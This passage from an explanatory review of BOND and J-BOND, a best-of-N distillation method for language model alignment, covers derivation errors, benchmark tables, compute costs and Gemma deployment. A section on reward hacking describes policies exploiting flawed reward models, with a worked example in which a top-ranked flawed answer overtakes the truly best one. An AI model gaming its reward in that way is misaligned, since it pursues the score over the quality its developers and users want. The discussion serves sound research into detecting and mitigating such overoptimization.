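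Section 4.2 also omits the logarithm from the practical reward, giving it as just the estimated quantile. The logarithm belongs there because the reward comes from log π_BoN, and Section 5 includes it. Without it, training would aim for a different distribution. In the earlier three-answer example with N = 4, the target probabilities for the poor, decent and excellent answers would be 23%, 35% and 42% instead of 15%, 37% and 48% (both without the correction term). The appendix has a smaller error. One line in the derivation of the backward gradient divides r_BOND by N − 1 instead of multiplying by it, though the final line is correct.

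Tang and Munos found another mistake in several open-source projects. The programmer enters log π(y) − log π_anchor(y) as a loss and lets the software differentiate it. The gradient then averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. J-BOND must instead treat the log ratio as a fixed number that multiplies ∇ log π(y). Both logarithms must also cover the whole answer, because a penalty computed separately for each token (a word or piece of a word) leaves out how early tokens affect later ones.

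## Judging the results: tests, reward overoptimization and use by others

### Comparison with standard RLHF

In the main test of J-BOND, Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B as a chat model with J-BOND, and separately with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm that maximizes the standard RLHF objective. For REINFORCE, they sampled two answers per prompt and used the reward of each as the baseline for the other. Because REINFORCE's results depend on the KL penalty coefficient, they ran it four times, with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

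In the REINFORCE runs, larger KL coefficients kept the policy closer to the reference policy but also limited its reward. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL divergence grew steadily, and its reward/KL trade-off was better than any REINFORCE run's. Unlike REINFORCE, J-BOND rewards rank instead of raw score, adds supervised training on the better anchor answer, and measures distance from a moving anchor instead of a fixed reference policy. The comparison therefore supports J-BOND as a whole but doesn't show how much the best-of-N target contributes.

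The researchers also tested the trained models on four benchmarks and had Gemini, a larger Google model, compare the trained models' answers with those of three open models from the company Mistral. The comparison scores run from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

| Test | Standard RLHF | J-BOND | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6% | 31.2% | +4.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 45.4% | 54.2% | +8.8 |
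| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8% | 28.0% | +1.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 53.3% | 54.1% | +0.8 |
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.02 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.01 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 | +0.03 |

J-BOND did better on every test, and Sessa and colleagues call its advantage consistent and significant. But they give no error bars, and for each method they report the best of several checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

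Given the sizes of the standard test sets, and assuming the two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points on GSM8K, 3 on GPQA, and a little under 1 on MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. Only the GSM8K gain is clearly larger than its standard error. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so the standard RLHF model's score of 26.6% is barely better than guessing. Picking the best checkpoint tends to inflate both methods' scores and favors whichever method had more checkpoints to choose from. The paper doesn't report how many each had.

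The gains in the side-by-side comparisons are tiny. In the WARP experiments, Gemma 7B also scored 0.07 against Mixtral 8x7B after ordinary reinforcement learning with a moving-average anchor. The prompts and reward models may have differed, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, the moving average might account for much of J-BOND's lead, and a REINFORCE run with the same kind of anchor would have been a more informative baseline.

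### Comparison with vBoN

The conference version of the paper also compares J-BOND with vBoN, Amini and colleagues' method. vBoN has the same best-of-N target but uses only the backward KL divergence, a fixed N and a fixed reference policy. Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with vBoN for N = 4, 8, 64, 128 and 512. Each run's reward and KL divergence depended on N, while J-BOND kept improving and had the better trade-off between the two.

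Sessa and colleagues used a modified version of vBoN. The original estimates each reward quantile from several reference answers, which they consider impractical with millions of prompts. They replaced this estimate with J-BOND's all-or-nothing reward, which uses only two reference answers.

That substitution is a serious handicap when N is large. Compared with the reference policy, true best-of-512 sampling makes an answer at the 99th percentile about 170 times less likely relative to the very best answers. The optimal policy for the two-sample reward makes it only about 13% less likely, because two random reference answers almost never both beat an answer that good. The problem is smaller for J-BOND because its anchor improves along with the policy, which keeps the comparisons informative.

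The result is therefore good evidence that a moving anchor helps when samples are scarce. It provides little evidence about vBoN with accurate quantiles, which did better than standard KL-constrained reinforcement learning in Amini and colleagues' own tests.

### Does BOND resist reward hacking?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND is more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF, but their experiments don't test this. Their reward curves come from the reward model used in training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, such scores kept rising after real quality had started to fall, so a rising curve can't rule out overoptimization. The benchmarks are independent of the reward model, but reporting only the best checkpoint would hide any later decline. A proper test would train BOND and standard RLHF against the same flawed reward model and track both with an independent measure of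 quality.

A sound argument supports part of the conjecture. Under Theorem 1, best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, so a perfect round of best-of-2 can at most double its probability. An answer that exploits the reward model but appears only once in a million attempts would need about 20 rounds to become the model's usual answer. RLHF on raw scores has no such limit, so BOND should give developers more time to notice this kind of failure.

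It offers no such protection when the reward model ranks a common flaw too highly, and even a rare flaw eventually gets selected. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with an exact example. A model has five possible answers, and the best, with a true reward of 0.90, comes up 16% of the time. The reward model ranks two rarer answers above it. The top-ranked answer has a true reward of only 0.10 and a probability of 0.5%.

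The paper calculates what best-of-N sampling does to the true reward. Since each perfect round of best-of-2 doubles N, the same numbers also show what would happen to iterative BOND if it matched every target exactly:

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent N | Reward model's score | True reward | Probability of the flawed favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 1% |
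| 2 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 27% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 72% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

The true reward more than doubles after three rounds but is below its starting value after ten, although the reward model's score rises throughout. Neither feature behind the conjecture prevents this, because the flawed answer ranks highest.

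Experiments with real models also show how much the results depend on the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers sampled up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from two small Gemma models. Three reward models each picked the best answers, and a separate 7-billion-parameter model judged the picks. The reward model trained with the standard loss scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the judge rated those picks lowest. The judge rated the picks of the paper's own reward model highest. These experiments tested best-of-N sampling, not BOND, but a policy that perfectly matched the best-of-N distribution would have the same faults.

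Much recent work therefore tries to correct the reward or the selection. Sriraman and Block propose a version of best-of-N sampling that penalizes candidates the reference policy was unlikely to generate, and prove that it mitigates reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses ideas from curiosity-driven exploration to make the selection more pessimistic without retraining the reward model. It also cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces but does not eliminate reward hacking. BOND could in principle learn from a corrected selection too, since its supervised part trains on whichever answer is selected.

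### Deciding when to stop

Sessa and colleagues say a key advantage of J-BOND is that it doesn't require a fixed level of regularization. In their Gemma 7B run, the KL divergence from the reference policy grew linearly, and nothing in the method makes this growth stop at a good point. Perfect repeated best-of-2 would produce much the same growth, since each doubling of N eventually adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the divergence.

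Dai and Du (2026) explain the general reason in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy changes which policy is optimal, whereas a penalty towards the previous policy only limits the size of each step. Under the second kind of penalty, the policy still concentrates on the answers with the highest reward over many updates. J-BOND's anchor follows the policy, so its penalties mostly limit step size.

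Developers using J-BOND therefore still have to choose how much optimization to allow, but they can do so after training. They can save checkpoints during one run, evaluate them with human raters or a separate reward model, and keep the last one before quality declines. This is more convenient than training again for each penalty coefficient. The advantage over ordinary RLHF may be smaller than it looks, though, because Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. Their finding suggests that developers could also run REINFORCE once with a weak penalty and choose among its checkpoints.

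### Is the training too expensive?

Yang and colleagues call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" because every round needs several samples per prompt. Their alternative, WIND ("win rate dominance"), raises an answer's chance of beating another answer, rather than the log of that chance as iterative BOND does. They prove that the two goals have the same solution when there is no KL penalty, and that their solutions stay close when the penalty is small.

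Removing the logarithm reduces the amount of sampling needed. WIND draws two answers from the current policy and uses a preference model to judge which is better. One win or loss is a very noisy estimate of an answer's win rate, but WIND fits the policy by least squares, which learns the average outcome over many examples, so one opponent per answer is enough. This doesn't work directly for BOND, because averaging logarithms doesn't give the logarithm of the average.

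Yang and colleagues tested WIND on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. They report that it was much more sample-efficient than the other methods when generating training data. After the third round, it also scored higher than the J-BOND variant they used as a baseline:

| Test | J-BOND variant | WIND |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| HellaSwag | 77.4 | 79.3 |
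| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| MT-Bench | 7.78 | 8.20 |

The differences on GSM8K and MMLU are too small to mean much, but WIND's scores generally improved from round to round, unlike those of the J-BOND variant.

The objection that BOND takes too much compute is fair for the basic version, which drew 16 reference answers per prompt in the XSum tests just to estimate quantiles. It is much weaker for J-BOND, which needs three answers per prompt. WIND and the REINFORCE baseline each need two, so J-BOND generates 50% more text per prompt, a real increase but hardly a prohibitive one.

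Whether J-BOND training is worth the compute depends on how many people will use the model. With batches of 128 prompts, 1,000 steps of J-BOND generate 384,000 answers. Best-of-16 sampling generates 15 extra answers per user question, which adds up to the same number after 25,600 questions. Even if scoring the answers and updating the weights made training take ten times as much compute, the two methods would break even at 256,000 questions, which a popular chatbot can receive in well under a day. This assumes that the trained policy is about as good as best-of-16 sampling. For a model with few users, sampling several answers may take less compute.

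Dai and Du describe fine-tuning in general as a way to do the search for good answers during training. Bo Dai also co-invented WIND.

### Use in Google's models

Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train models it released before publishing the method. In the July 2024 preprint, Sessa and colleagues list these as Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, which use a more memory-efficient architecture, and CodeGemma 1.1, a programming model. They also report that Gemma 1.1 7B outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 in safety and in following instructions. The conference version omits this paragraph without explanation.

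Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3 (March 2025) with a combination of BOND, WARM and WARP, and Ramé is an author of the technical report. The company doesn't say how it improved BOND for these models. Some rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human preferences. Others came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems, which are harder to exploit than a model of human preferences.

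The original J-BOND reward would have been a poor fit for such right-or-wrong tasks. Suppose the anchor solves a problem 10% of the time. J-BOND penalizes a wrong answer only if both anchor answers are right, which happens 1% of the time. With only J-BOND's backward part, the optimal policy would solve the problem 10.3% of the time, compared with 19% for best-of-2 sampling. The supervised part would still provide a useful signal, but a developer working on hard math problems would have good reason to change the reward.

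On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models' answers, Gemma 3 27B scored 1338, against 1220 for Gemma 2 27B. That gap corresponds to winning about two thirds of direct comparisons. But Google DeepMind also changed the architecture, the training data and the way the model learns from a larger teacher model. It published no test that isolates BOND, so the result shows that BOND can be part of a successful training recipe but not how much it contributes.

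Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. It doesn't mention BOND, WARM or WARP. Thirteen of BOND's twenty authors, including Sessa and Ramé, are core contributors to Gemma 4, so some version of BOND may well still be in use, but there is no public confirmation.
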